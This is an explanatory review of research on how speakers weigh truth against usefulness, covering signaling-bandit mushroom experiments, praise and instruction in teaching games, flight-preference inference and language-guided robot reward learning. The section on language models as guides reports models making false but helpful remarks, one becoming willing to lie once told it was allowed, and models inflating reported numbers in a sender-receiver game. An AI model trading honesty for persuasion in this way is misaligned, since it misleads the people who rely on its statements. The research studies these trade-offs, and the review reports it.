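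## Do speakers describe values truthfully?

The guide in the 2022 model will say whatever gets the tourist a better mushroom, even if it is false, but the people who played the guide nearly always gave true descriptions. How a tourist should interpret "spotted is worth +1" therefore depends on which kind of guide is speaking, since only the truthful kind means it literally.

### Why a helpful guide would exaggerate

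In the patch from the start of the report, a spotted red mushroom is worth 1, a solid blue one −2 and a striped blue one −3. The tourist picks the mushroom that seems best more reliably when the gap in apparent value is bigger. The true remark "spotted is worth +1" therefore leads them to the spotted red mushroom 91 percent of the time, and the false remark "spotted is worth +2" does so 99.5 percent of the time. The guide's objective doesn't penalize false remarks, so the guide should prefer the false one.

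| Remark | True? | Reward at this patch | Future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue is worth −2" | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| "Spotted is worth +2" | No | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| "Red is worth +2" | No | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Three of these remarks make the spotted red mushroom look better than the other two mushrooms by exactly 2, so they work equally well here. A guide who thinks only about this patch has no reason to choose the true remark. The choice matters a great deal at later patches, because red is an average colour and a tourist who believes it is worth +2 does no better than one who picks at random.

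Exaggerating the value of spots, on the other hand, helps at later patches too. The tourist has heard about only one feature, so they have nothing to weigh it against, and the exaggeration just makes their picks more reliable. It does harm once the tourist knows about other features. Suppose they know what the colours are worth and are choosing between a solid green mushroom, worth 2, and a spotted red one, worth 1. If they believe spots are worth +1, they take the green one 95 percent of the time. If they believe spots are worth +2, the two look equally good and they take the worse one half the time.

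### Signaling bandits

Models of communication had long differed on whether speakers try to influence what listeners believe or what listeners do. The usual experiments couldn't settle this. Most were versions of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which the speaker knows which option is correct and the listener doesn't. Only the correct option earns a reward, so a speaker who gives the listener true beliefs also leads them to the reward.

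Sumers and colleagues introduced signaling bandits in 2021 to pull these aims apart. Every option in the game has some value, and the speaker can only say how much a feature is worth. The mushroom world without its instructions is a game of this kind. They compared three speakers:

- The belief-aiming speaker maximises ln P(w | u), where P(w | u) is the probability that the listener gives to the true weights after hearing u.
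- The action-aiming speaker picks out the best option in view, a*, and maximises ln π(a* | u), where π(a* | u) is the chance that the listener takes it. Sumers and colleagues liken this to imperative language.
- The reward-aiming speaker maximises Σ π(a | u) · R(a, w), the listener's expected reward over the options in view. This is the quantity that the guide's objective called Present(u).

In a simulated Lewis game, all three speakers behaved identically and said only true things, but in the richer game they behaved differently from one another. Each speaker in the simulations below considered either the three options in view or all nine, and the last column gives the listener's average reward over all 84 patches.

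| Speaker's aim | Options considered | True remarks | Listener takes the best option | Reward in view | General reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One action | 3 | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Reward | 3 | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Beliefs | 9 | 100% | 50% | – | 0.54 |
| One action | 9 | 44% | 57% | – | 0.75 |
| Reward | 9 | 53% | 63% | – | 0.95 |

The belief-aiming speaker never says anything false, because a false remark would make the listener assign zero probability to the true weights. But it doesn't consider which true remarks are useful. Each of the six true remarks tells the listener one of the six weights, so the speaker chooses among them at random and is as likely to say "red is worth 0" as "green is worth +2".

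With three options in view, the reward-aiming speaker is truthful 36 percent of the time. A speaker who chose remarks at random would be truthful 20 percent of the time, since only six of the 30 possible remarks are true.

The action-aiming speaker gets its listener to choose the best option more often than the reward-aiming speaker does, but its listener earns less reward because it ignores what happens when the listener chooses something else. In one of the paper's sets of coloured shapes, the listener chose the best shape 74 percent of the time with the action-aiming speaker and 63 percent of the time with the reward-aiming speaker. The listener still earned slightly more reward with the reward-aiming speaker (0.48 against 0.46) because that speaker steered it away from a blue square.

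### Why a wider view favours truth

When the reward-aiming speaker considers all nine options, it tells the truth 53 percent of the time and its listener's general reward rises from 0.52 to 0.95. Saying "Red is worth +2" helps at a patch where the best mushroom happens to be the only red one, but it doesn't help across all nine mushrooms, where the red ones average 0. Only remarks that point the listener towards a feature that really is good, or away from one that really is bad, still help.

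Under the model, this speaker says "green is worth +2" 40 percent of the time and "green is worth +1" another 24 percent, so more than half of its false remarks understate the value of the best feature. This is a mistake by the speaker's own standards, because the understatement earns the listener less. Sumers and colleagues had set the speaker's reliability fairly low, at β = 2. A speaker that never makes mistakes says "green is worth +2" every time, so it is always truthful and its listener earns 1.28 in general. A speaker that never makes mistakes but considers only three options is truthful 49 percent of the time, and its listener earns 0.71 in general.

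However, the perfect score for truthfulness depends on which remarks are available. The highest value the speaker can state is +2, which happens to be the true value of green. If the speaker could say "green is worth +3", it would, because the listener would then take green mushrooms slightly more reliably. The speaker can already exaggerate the value of spots, and when all nine mushrooms are on offer, "spotted is worth +2" scores 0.99 while the truth scores 0.86. This wider view therefore discourages remarks that point the wrong way but does little to prevent exaggeration. To avoid exaggerating, the speaker has to foresee a wider range of decisions, such as how much to pay for a spotted mushroom, or care about truth for its own sake.

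### A speaker who cares about both

*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, which Sumers and colleagues published in 2023, gives the speaker both aims:

U(u) = λ · Reward(u) + (1 − λ) · Truth(u) − Cost(u)

Reward(u) is the listener's expected reward, as before. Truth(u) is +1 for a true remark and −1 for a false one. Cost(u) is the effort of making the remark, which is zero in the simplest version. The weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener's reward.

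At the patch above, "spotted is worth +2" earns the tourist 0.30 more than "spotted is worth +1", but it scores 2 less for truth. The guide should exaggerate only if 0.30λ is greater than 2(1 − λ), which is true when λ is above 0.87.

Sumers and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with the mushroom game. In one, participants chose freely from all 30 descriptions. In the other, they saw a patch and a single remark, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Many of these remarks put truth and usefulness in conflict. In both experiments, the researchers encouraged some participants to favour truth and others to favour relevance, and left the rest unbiased. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a page in a code library of theories of meaning, gives the values of λ that fit the answers best:

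| Task | Biased towards truth | Unbiased | Biased towards relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a remark | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Speaking or staying silent | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

None of the six values is 0 or 1. Sumers and colleagues conclude that people pursue both truth and usefulness, and that when the two conflict, people trade them off by degrees instead of always putting one first. Unbiased participants were more willing to make a false remark the more it would help. The errors left over in the free-choice experiment also suggested that remarks with negative values take more effort, so a guide may prefer "green is good" to "blue is bad" for reasons unrelated to truth or usefulness.

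People who nearly always tell the truth when choosing from a menu will also endorse falsehoods, because their alternatives are different. At our patch, a tourist who hears nothing picks at random and can expect −1.33, while one who hears the false remark "spotted is worth +2" can expect 0.98. If silence counts as neither true nor false, a guide with any λ above 0.30 should make the false remark rather than say nothing. Given the full menu, the same guide would say "blue is worth −2", which is true and works just as well. People therefore look more scrupulous when the menu includes a good true remark than they would without one.

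The meaning of the weights also depends on the units. Truth runs from −1 to +1 in the formula and mushroom values run from −3 to +3, so a λ of 0.55 doesn't mean that people care about truth and usefulness almost equally. If every mushroom were worth ten times as much, a guide with the same λ would lie much more readily. The weights are good for comparing speakers who face the same stakes, but they don't measure how honest anyone would be about a house or a medical treatment.

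### How the two aims are related

Aiming at true beliefs is a special case of aiming at reward. Suppose the tourist has to guess the guide's weights, and earns 1 for the right guess and 0 for any other. A tourist who chooses each guess with the probability they assign to it earns P(w | u) on average, and the belief-aiming speaker's utility is the logarithm of that average. Before the guide speaks, a tourist with the usual uniform beliefs has a one in 15,625 chance of guessing right. Any true description raises this chance to one in 3,125, and any false one lowers it to zero.

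Linglib's *The Identity Decision Problem* restates this and several related results from the 2023 paper. (What the library formally proves about the guessing game is modest, namely that a decision problem exists in which a right guess earns 1. The link with the logarithm is in the commentary.)

Many linguists explain relevance through a "question under discussion", which divides the possible states of the world into groups. A remark is relevant if it helps to identify the right group. Any such question can be turned into a decision problem by offering a prize for naming the right group. But not every decision problem can be turned into such a question, because all wrong answers to a question count the same, while in decisions some mistakes are often worse than others. If the prize shrinks steadily as a guess gets further from the truth, a close guess is worth more than a distant one, and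 dividing the states into right and wrong groups loses that difference. Similarly, the tourist makes a much smaller mistake by taking the second-best mushroom than by taking the worst.

The paper also shows that when a speaker has no idea what decision the listener faces, and so weighs every possible decision equally, serving the listener's interests amounts to giving them accurate beliefs. This generalizes the finding about nine mushrooms. It also applies to exaggeration, because at least one possible decision depends on whether spots are worth +1 or +2. Real speakers know something about what the listener will do but not everything, so some concern for truth would be a sensible habit even if they cared only about consequences. The experiments can't show whether people follow the habit for that reason or because they dislike saying false things.

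### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that conversation follows a set of maxims. One is not to say what you believe to be false, and another is to be relevant. Philosophers and linguists have argued ever since about how the two are related, because people often break the first without seeming to do anything wrong. Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will usually say it is 3:10. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber attribute this to a disposition to be relevant instead of strictly accurate. A rounded time is easier to process and often has the same consequences for the person who asked.

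In the combined model, speakers value both maxims rather than following them as rules. Rounding the time saves effort and usually doesn't hurt the listener, though it makes the answer less truthful. When the listener is setting a watch, a rounded answer is less useful, so people give the exact time. So standards of truthfulness can change between conversations while λ stays the same.

The experimental results count against the view that people care only about the listener's reward. Linglib's claim that they falsified relevance theory, the school to which Sperber belongs, is too strong. The claim assumes that the theory predicts a λ of 1, but relevance theorists define relevance by what a hearer can conclude from a remark and how much effort that takes, while the experiments measured it by how good a mushroom the tourist gets.

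*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the reward-aiming objective outside the mushroom game, to answers to "why?" questions. On this account, a good explanation helps the listener with the decisions they face, which may be quite abstract.

### What the listener should make of it

If speakers value truth for its own sake, a listener can rely more on a description's literal meaning. When a true remark and a false one would earn the tourist the same reward, the combined model makes the guide exp{2β(1 − λ)} times as likely to choose the true one. With β = 3, this factor is 49 for a guide with λ = 0.35, about 15 for λ = 0.55 and only 2.5 for λ = 0.85. For a guide who cares only about reward, the factor is 1, and the tourist learns from the remark only that the guide thought it would help. The pragmatic listeners in the 2022 experiment lost reward on descriptions because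 they assumed such a guide.

Some concern for usefulness also makes a guide's choice of feature informative. A guide with λ = 0 mentions features at random, so the tourist can't tell from a mention of green whether green matters more than texture. The tourist can trust the number given by a guide with an intermediate λ, who has probably also picked a feature worth mentioning.

All of this assumes that the guide wants the tourist to do well. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths) models a listener who allows for the speaker's self-interest. Such a listener may conclude the opposite of what the speaker intends. If a stallholder who sells only spotted mushrooms says that spots are worth +1, a customer may reason that the stallholder would have claimed more if there were more to claim. When a weak argument for something makes people believe it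 less, psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) reports that a pragmatic listener model, in which the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker, explained participants' judgments better than the alternatives.

### Language models as guides

In 2024, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* gave seven language models the guide's role. Each model saw the feature values and a patch of three mushrooms, then chose one of the 30 descriptions. The researchers ran the task with and without a request to reason first, and fitted λ to the answers. In the table, a remark counts as helpful if it improved the tourist's expected reward. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

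| Model | True remarks | Helpful remarks | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 89% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Mixtral, before human feedback | 63% → 55% | 61% → 60% | 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Mixtral, after human feedback | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% | 0.50 → 0.85 |
| Llama 2, before human feedback | 41% → 56% | 51% → 87% | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| Llama 2, after human feedback | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.90 |

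The gain in truthfulness from human feedback almost disappeared when the two open models reasoned first, shrinking to one or two percentage points.

Some false remarks may have been mistakes rather than strategy. In one example, Mixtral worked out that a spotted green mushroom was worth +1 in total, then told the tourist that green was worth +1, when green was worth −1. The remark steered the tourist well, and the researchers count it as helpful but dishonest, but Mixtral may have mistakenly given the mushroom's value as the colour's. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo made almost no false remarks and were also among the most helpful, so a model that could find a good true remark seldom had to choose between honesty and helpfulness.

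The researchers also let the models choose between making a set remark and staying silent. GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first, had a λ of 0.06, compared with 0.75 for unbiased people. When the researchers told it that its only responsibility was the tourists' mushrooms and added "You are allowed to lie", its λ rose to 0.75. So the model could trade truth for usefulness in much the way people do, but only with permission. With permission, its λ also rose to 0.75 in two other roles, from 0.10 as an estate agent and from 0 as a waiter. A listener can therefore take such a model more literally than they could take a person, at least until someone changes its instructions.

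Nobody seems to have published a test of newer models in the mushroom game by late 2026, but *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies the same method to polite speech. It fits weights to what language models say when honest feedback would hurt, with separate weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to be a certain sort of speaker.

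In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a game between a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the listener a message. The listener then picks a number, trying to match the one the speaker saw. The speaker wants the pick to be higher than that number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

In the standard theory of this game, by the economists Crawford and Sobel, the speaker's most informative credible message is vague. With a bias of 0.12, the speaker says only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the listener picks the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. A speaker who sees 0.2 would like the listener to pick 0.32, which is nearer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the speaker has no reason to lie about the range.

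The models did something much simpler and added the bias to the number. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias. A listener who took the message literally would be off by about the bias, but one who had learned the habit could subtract it and recover the number. On a scale where 1 means that the messages reveal everything, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, leaving out one model that often broke the message format. The theory's vague speaker scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. Four of the eight models work through a problem before answering. They didn't use the theory's strategy unprompted, but when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the strategy uses, they stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages. The other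 four almost never did, even when told.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the added bias "exaggeration", a term that treats the message as a description of the true number. But the models sent the number they would most like the listener to pick, so the message isn't exaggerated if it is read as an instruction.

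## What changes when people speak freely?

The guides in the mushroom experiments chose their remarks from menus, so every remark was either an instruction or a description, and the listener knew what else the guide could have said. People typing freely into a chat box can also write "good job", which doesn't fit either category, or "I like the cheap JetBlue flight", which may be both an instruction and a description. Two studies tried to infer speakers' values from messages like these, one using a collecting game and the other using flight bookings.

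### Praise, commands and descriptions

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a ten-round game. In each round, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect some of 20 coloured objects, five in each corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined by how much. After each round the teacher could send the learner any messages they liked. The objects changed every round, and the players' bonus depended on the learner's score.

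The messages fell into three kinds:

- Evaluative remarks praise or criticise what the learner just did, as in "Keep it up excellent".
- Imperative remarks name something the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better".
- Descriptive remarks say what is good or bad, as in "The light-blue squares are high valued".

Evaluative remarks appeared in 63 percent of rounds, descriptive ones in 34 percent and imperative ones in 6 percent. Some teachers used more than one kind in a round. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, the teachers went back to describing. Praise is quick to type but informative only if the learner has just done something worth repeating.

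### From a remark to a set of weights

The game has nine kinds of object, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, and the learner has to estimate a weight for each. Sumers and colleagues' method breaks every remark into two parts. One is its sentiment ζ, a number for how positive or negative the words are. The other is a list f of the kinds of object the remark is about, expressed as shares that add up to 1. The method then assumes that

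ζ = f · w + noise

In other words, it treats the sentiment as a noisy measurement of the average weight of the objects in question. The three kinds of remark differ only in where f comes from. For praise or criticism, f comes from the objects the learner just collected; for an imperative, from the objects in the corner the teacher named; and for a description, from the objects the teacher mentioned.

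The learner starts out believing that each weight is about 0, give or take 5 (a normal distribution with variance 25), and that the noise has variance ½. By the usual formula for Bayesian regression, its estimate for object kind i after one remark is

wᵢ = 25 · fᵢ · ζ / (25 · Σ fⱼ² + ½)

The table applies this to three remarks from the experiment, with the sentiment scores the researchers report. The objects in the first two rows are made up for illustration.

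| Remark | ζ | What it is about | Estimates after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | The learner collected three blue squares and a yellow triangle | Blue square 19.8, yellow triangle 6.6 |
| "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The corner has two blue squares, two blue triangles and a yellow circle | Blue square 17.9, blue triangle 17.9, yellow circle 8.9 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Blue squares | Blue square 12.7 |

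The estimates go above 10, the highest value an object could have, because the researchers multiplied the output of a standard sentiment program by 30. They chose that factor by trial and error. The high estimates do little harm, since a learner deciding what to collect mostly needs to know how the objects compare.

If yellow objects are bad in this teacher's scheme, the first two remarks have misled the learner about them. The learner gives the yellow triangle some of the credit for a good round, and gives the yellow circle some because it happened to be in a good corner. The mushroom tourist had the same problem when they gave red some of the credit for a spotted red mushroom. The description avoids this problem and leaves the learner less uncertain. It reduces the standard deviation of the learner's estimate for blue squares from 5 to 0.7, while the imperative reduces it only to 3.8.

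A second remark can correct the estimates made from the first. Suppose the teacher praises the round in the first row and then adds "I think Yellow is bad", which has a sentiment of −16 and applies equally to all three yellow shapes. The estimate for the yellow triangle falls from 6.6 to −9.4. The estimate for the blue square rises from 19.8 to 24.9, although the teacher didn't mention it again, because all of the praise is now attributed to the blue squares.

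### How well the learners did

Sumers and colleagues tested three artificial learners. The "literal" learner works as described above. The "pragmatic" learner adds two rules of thumb based on Grice's maxims. If a remark has no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", the learner treats it as positive. And after each remark, it lowers its estimates for everything the teacher didn't mention. This learner is much simpler than the pragmatic listener of the mushroom experiments, since it doesn't account for what else the teacher could have said. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on 388 rounds from the human pairs to predict the weights directly from the words and the learner's behaviour.

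The researchers then paired 148 new people with these learners, one each. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Teachers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 55 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner performed nearly as well as the human learners with less information, since the humans could also see their score after each round. The comparison is loose, though, because the teachers came from different recruitment sites and some human learners ignored what their teachers told them. Sumers and colleagues kept those pairs in the data.

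The learners also improved faster with live teachers than with recorded messages from the earlier pairs. A live teacher can respond to the learner's own mistakes rather than those of a learner in an earlier pair.

To compare the three kinds of remark, the researchers gave the learners one kind at a time, drawn at random from the human pairs' messages, and had them play 100 test levels after each remark. Sumers and colleagues report these average scores, with none for the network on imperatives:

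| Learner | All remarks | Evaluative | Descriptive | Imperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Neural network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

The rules of thumb helped most with descriptions, raising the score by nearly 18 points. In the mushroom experiment, inference had made the results with descriptions slightly worse. The results probably differ because the two learners make different assumptions about the speaker. The mushroom listener assumed that guides would exaggerate, but they were nearly always truthful. The learner in the collecting game assumes that teachers will mention what is good and leave out what isn't, and these teachers mostly did. Negative descriptions were so rare that the neural network never learned to handle them. A teacher who only said what to avoid would mislead the pragmatic learner too,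 because it would lower its estimates for the good objects each time the teacher failed to mention them.

### Why imperatives did badly in this game

The game put instructions at an unusual disadvantage, so the gap between 58.2 and 31.7 is weaker evidence than it seems that descriptions are more informative than instructions.

The best action was hard to put into words. A learner could take any combination of the five objects in one corner, which made 31 combinations per corner and 124 in all. To name the best one, a speaker had to say something like "go top left and take both blue squares and the blue triangles, but leave the yellow circle". It was easier to say that blue squares are good, and Sumers and colleagues give this as the reason imperatives were so rare. At a mushroom patch with three options, a speaker can name the best one in a few words.

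The timing also put instructions at a disadvantage. Teachers spoke only after the round was over, and the same set of objects never came back, so the learner never had a chance to obey an instruction. In the horizon model, the advantage of instructions lies in present reward, and here they earned none.

Finally, the learner interpreted imperatives crudely. Every imperative in the data referred to a corner, and the learner gave credit to everything in that corner, including objects the teacher would have wanted it to leave. A learner that first worked out which objects in the corner were worth taking could have learned more from the same words. The sample was also small, at about 62 rounds (6 percent of 1,040).

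So the result shows that vague commands about finished rounds are poor evidence of what someone values. We can conclude much less from it about an order such as "take the spotted red one", which the listener can carry out immediately.

People in this experiment could say anything, but they had few things to talk about. The researchers could identify the relevant objects and corners with lists of words, such as "magenta" and "violet" for pink. A conversation about a holiday or software would need a far better way of working out what each remark is about.

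### Booking flights

Lin and colleagues built a game in which naming the right action was easy. One player, the customer, was assigned preferences about eight features of a flight, such as price, airline and number of stops. Each feature had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a customer could prefer expensive flights or long stopovers. The other player, the assistant, had to learn these preferences.

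In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the one they wanted. Each of five later rounds had three new flights, and the assistant could either choose one or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, asking lost 20 and a wrong choice lost 100. The customer therefore wanted the assistant to find the right flight now and to need less help later. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

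Some customers did little more than identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others tried to state all their preferences at once. Many were in between, as in "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight on the list and also suggests what the customer likes in general. Lin and colleagues don't count the utterances of each kind, and the count would depend on how one classified those in between.

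Their model doesn't draw a line. It treats each utterance as a mixture:

P(u | w, s) = α · P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

Here w is the customer's weights and s is the three flights on offer. The action term is the chance that a customer who wants the best of these flights would use the words u to point to it. The reward term is the chance that a customer with these preferences would use u to describe them, whatever flights are on offer. α is how much the customer cares about the choice at hand, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5. The pragmatic listener then reverses the model to infer which weights would have made the customer likely to say u.

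To see what the mixture does, suppose the list has a cheap JetBlue flight and two expensive flights on other airlines, and the customer says "the JetBlue flight". The assistant thinks the customer is equally likely to care only about JetBlue or only about price. Either customer would want this flight, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the cheap flight" identify it equally well, so the action term is 0.5 in both cases. But suppose that customers describing their preferences would mention JetBlue 90 percent of the time if they cared about the airline and 10 percent if they cared about price.

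| | Cares about JetBlue | Cares about price | Chance that the customer cares about JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action term only (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Reward term only (α = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

A system that first identifies which flight the customer means and then infers preferences from that flight ends up at 50 percent because it ignores the customer's choice of words. A system that treats every utterance as a statement of preference may become too confident, because the customer might have said "JetBlue" only to identify the flight.

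### "The cheap JetBlue flight"

Lin and colleagues show why mixed utterances are hard to interpret with the example of a customer who says they like "the cheap jetblue flight." The customer may be fond of JetBlue, or may want the flight for some other reason and be using the airline's name to identify it.

What the words reveal about the customer's tastes depends on the other flights on the list. Suppose the other two are an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The customer then needs both words to identify the right flight, so the wording alone is weak evidence of their tastes. The choice of flight is much better evidence. If the flights are otherwise alike, a customer who passes over both alternatives probably likes both low prices and JetBlue.

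Now suppose the list has only one JetBlue flight. "The JetBlue flight" would have been enough to identify it, so the customer had some other reason to add "cheap", most obviously a preference for low prices. The word "JetBlue" is still ambiguous, because the customer may prefer that airline or may have named it only to identify the flight.

The same sentence therefore works mostly as an instruction with one list and partly as a description with another, even if the customer means the same thing both times. A program that labelled sentences by their wording alone would not detect this difference.

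### Stated preferences help early, and choices help later

Lin and colleagues tested the model's estimate of the weights on 1,000 new lists of three flights, measuring how often it picked the customer's best flight. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 52.8% |
| Stated preferences only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| The better of the two sources each time | 62.9% |
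| Three of the eight weights known exactly, the rest unknown | 60.2% |

Stated preferences were the better single source. Adding the action term improved on them by only 1.3 points, though the difference was statistically significant. The last two rows are benchmarks that use the right answers, which a real assistant wouldn't have.

The average gain is small, but it varies over the course of a game. After one or two utterances, the words are much more useful than the flight they refer to. Customers tend to mention the features they care about most, and knowing those is enough for many choices. The chosen flight alone is weak evidence, because many different sets of weights would make it the best of three.

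But customers also repeat themselves. Someone who loves JetBlue and slightly prefers to arrive late will probably mention JetBlue every time, and by the third time the assistant learns almost nothing from it. Because the flights keep changing, the list will eventually include two JetBlue flights, and the customer's choice between them may reveal their unstated preference for late arrival. So as utterances accumulated, the advantage of using both sources over actions alone shrank. The advantage over stated preferences alone generally grew, and became significant from the fifth utterance.

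There is less evidence for the later part. Few games had five or six utterances, so Lin and colleagues combined them, with fewer than 25 examples of each. In those games the assistant kept asking for help or choosing wrongly, and the customers may not have been typical.

Misidentified flights also weakened the action term. The model identified the flight the customer meant only 74 percent of the time, and each error made it learn from a flight the customer hadn't wanted. When the researchers left out the rounds with these errors, the advantage over stated preferences after six utterances rose from 2 points to 6. A booking site could get the same benefit by letting customers click on the flight they want.

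### Could an assistant tell which source to trust?

Always choosing the better source would have raised accuracy from 59.1 to 62.9 percent, about three times the gain from mixing the two equally. Some of that gain is unattainable, because picking the better result after seeing both benefits from luck as well as from real differences between utterances. Still, the gap suggests that a fixed α of 0.5 wastes some information.

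The amount a customer says seems to matter more than whether they say it as an order or as a preference. Customers' words were most useful, compared with the chosen flight, when they gave a long account of their tastes. With one that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!", stated preferences beat actions by 52 percentage points. Actions were ahead by 37 points with "the cheaper the better" and by 27 with "like american airlines best". Both of these also describe what the customer values, but each mentions only one feature, while the chosen flight gives some evidence about all eight.

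Modelling the customer's choice of words mattered more than adding the action term. Versions of the system that inferred preferences directly from the words, without estimating how likely each kind of customer was to say them, scored 53.6 and 52.7 percent. This fits the mushroom experiment, where much of the benefit also came from modelling why the speaker had chosen those words.

The scores probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because the researchers tested it on the 91 games in which the human players had scored highest. But the assigned preferences made the task harder in one way, because Lin and colleagues' system began with no information about what customers like, whereas an assistant for real travellers could start with the assumption that they prefer cheap flights.

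### Robots that combine speech with demonstrations

In robotics, a demonstration can take the place of the chosen flight. Someone guides a robot's arm around a laptop and says "stay away". The remark is phrased as an order, but it applies to every path the robot might take, so it is also evidence of what the person values. Recent systems use language models to interpret such remarks, but differ in how much they try to learn from them.

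*Masked IRL* uses the words mainly to decide what to ignore. Its robot carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and it represents the scene as 19 numbers for positions and angles. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the numbers matter. The system then learns a reward function by minimising

(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ · (change in reward when the irrelevant numbers change)

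The program calculates the second part by adding random noise to each irrelevant number and checking whether the reward changes. If the instruction was only about the laptop but the reward function responds to the person's position, the program applies a penalty, and the number λ sets its size. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers would permanently remove any that the language model had wrongly marked as irrelevant.

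In simulation, a standard method that only fed the sentence into the reward model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the researchers' system. The researchers then tested the system on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. They used each learned reward function to choose the best path from a set. Compared with the standard method's choices, the system's choices lost 45 percent less of the reward that the truly best path would have earned.

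The demonstration can also clarify the words. The researchers made some instructions vague by leaving out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). A language model then inferred the full instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path curved away from the laptop, for example, "Stay away" probably meant "Stay away from the laptop." The model was right 76 percent of the time.

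| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that really mattered | Share of the numbers that mattered that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying vague instructions made the system much better at leaving out what didn't matter, but it also missed slightly more of what did. These were mild tests of how the system handles people speaking freely, because a program wrote the vague instructions and each one was about a single feature.

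### How much, and how widely?

The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't specify how far away to stay or how long a detour is worth making. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the robot uses a person's corrections to decide which features belong in the reward function, then estimates their weights entirely from demonstrations. In the flight game, too, the trade-offs between features stayed unclear even when customers tried to list all their preferences.

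Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do infer weights from words, but cautiously. Their main example is a driver who turns the wheel of a partly self-driving car near some traffic cones. The turn changes the car's distance from the cones, but also from a puddle and the middle of the lane, so the turn alone doesn't show which of these the driver cared about. If the driver also says something, a language model estimates which features the remark is about, how much their weights should change, and how confident it is in that change. The system then combines these estimates with the evidence from the wheel.

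This is close to the method in the collecting game, where the learner also treated a remark as a noisy reading of the weights. But every remark in that game had the same noise variance of ½, so a vague remark counted as much as a precise one. With QuickLAP, "Stay away from cones" has low noise and leads to a large change in one weight, while "Stay away!" has more noise, so the system relies more on how the driver turned the wheel. In simulated driving and robot tasks, QuickLAP reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70 percent compared with using physical corrections alone or combining corrections and remarks by simpler rules.

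A remark also leaves open how widely it applies. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would presumably be just as unhappy to have it spilled on their phone. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model responds to each correction by adding a missing feature (distance from the laptop), broadening it if the reason behind the remark is broader (distance from any electronic device), and removing features that no longer seem relevant (distance from a bowl).

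The researchers compared this with an earlier method that could only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). The earlier method scored 1.00 when the robot's only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when the problem was a feature that was too narrow. Taking a remark to be about exactly the object it mentions can therefore make a robot behave worse, even if it remembers everything it hears.

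*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with the same problem when the person says nothing. A robot watches someone pack a paintbrush into a bag. A language model compares this with what the robot would have done by default and writes a sentence about what the person seems to want, such as packing art supplies. When the robot later encounters new objects, the language model uses that sentence to match each one to an object from training or mark it as irrelevant. The robot can then treat modelling clay as a paintbrush and use the reward function it already has.

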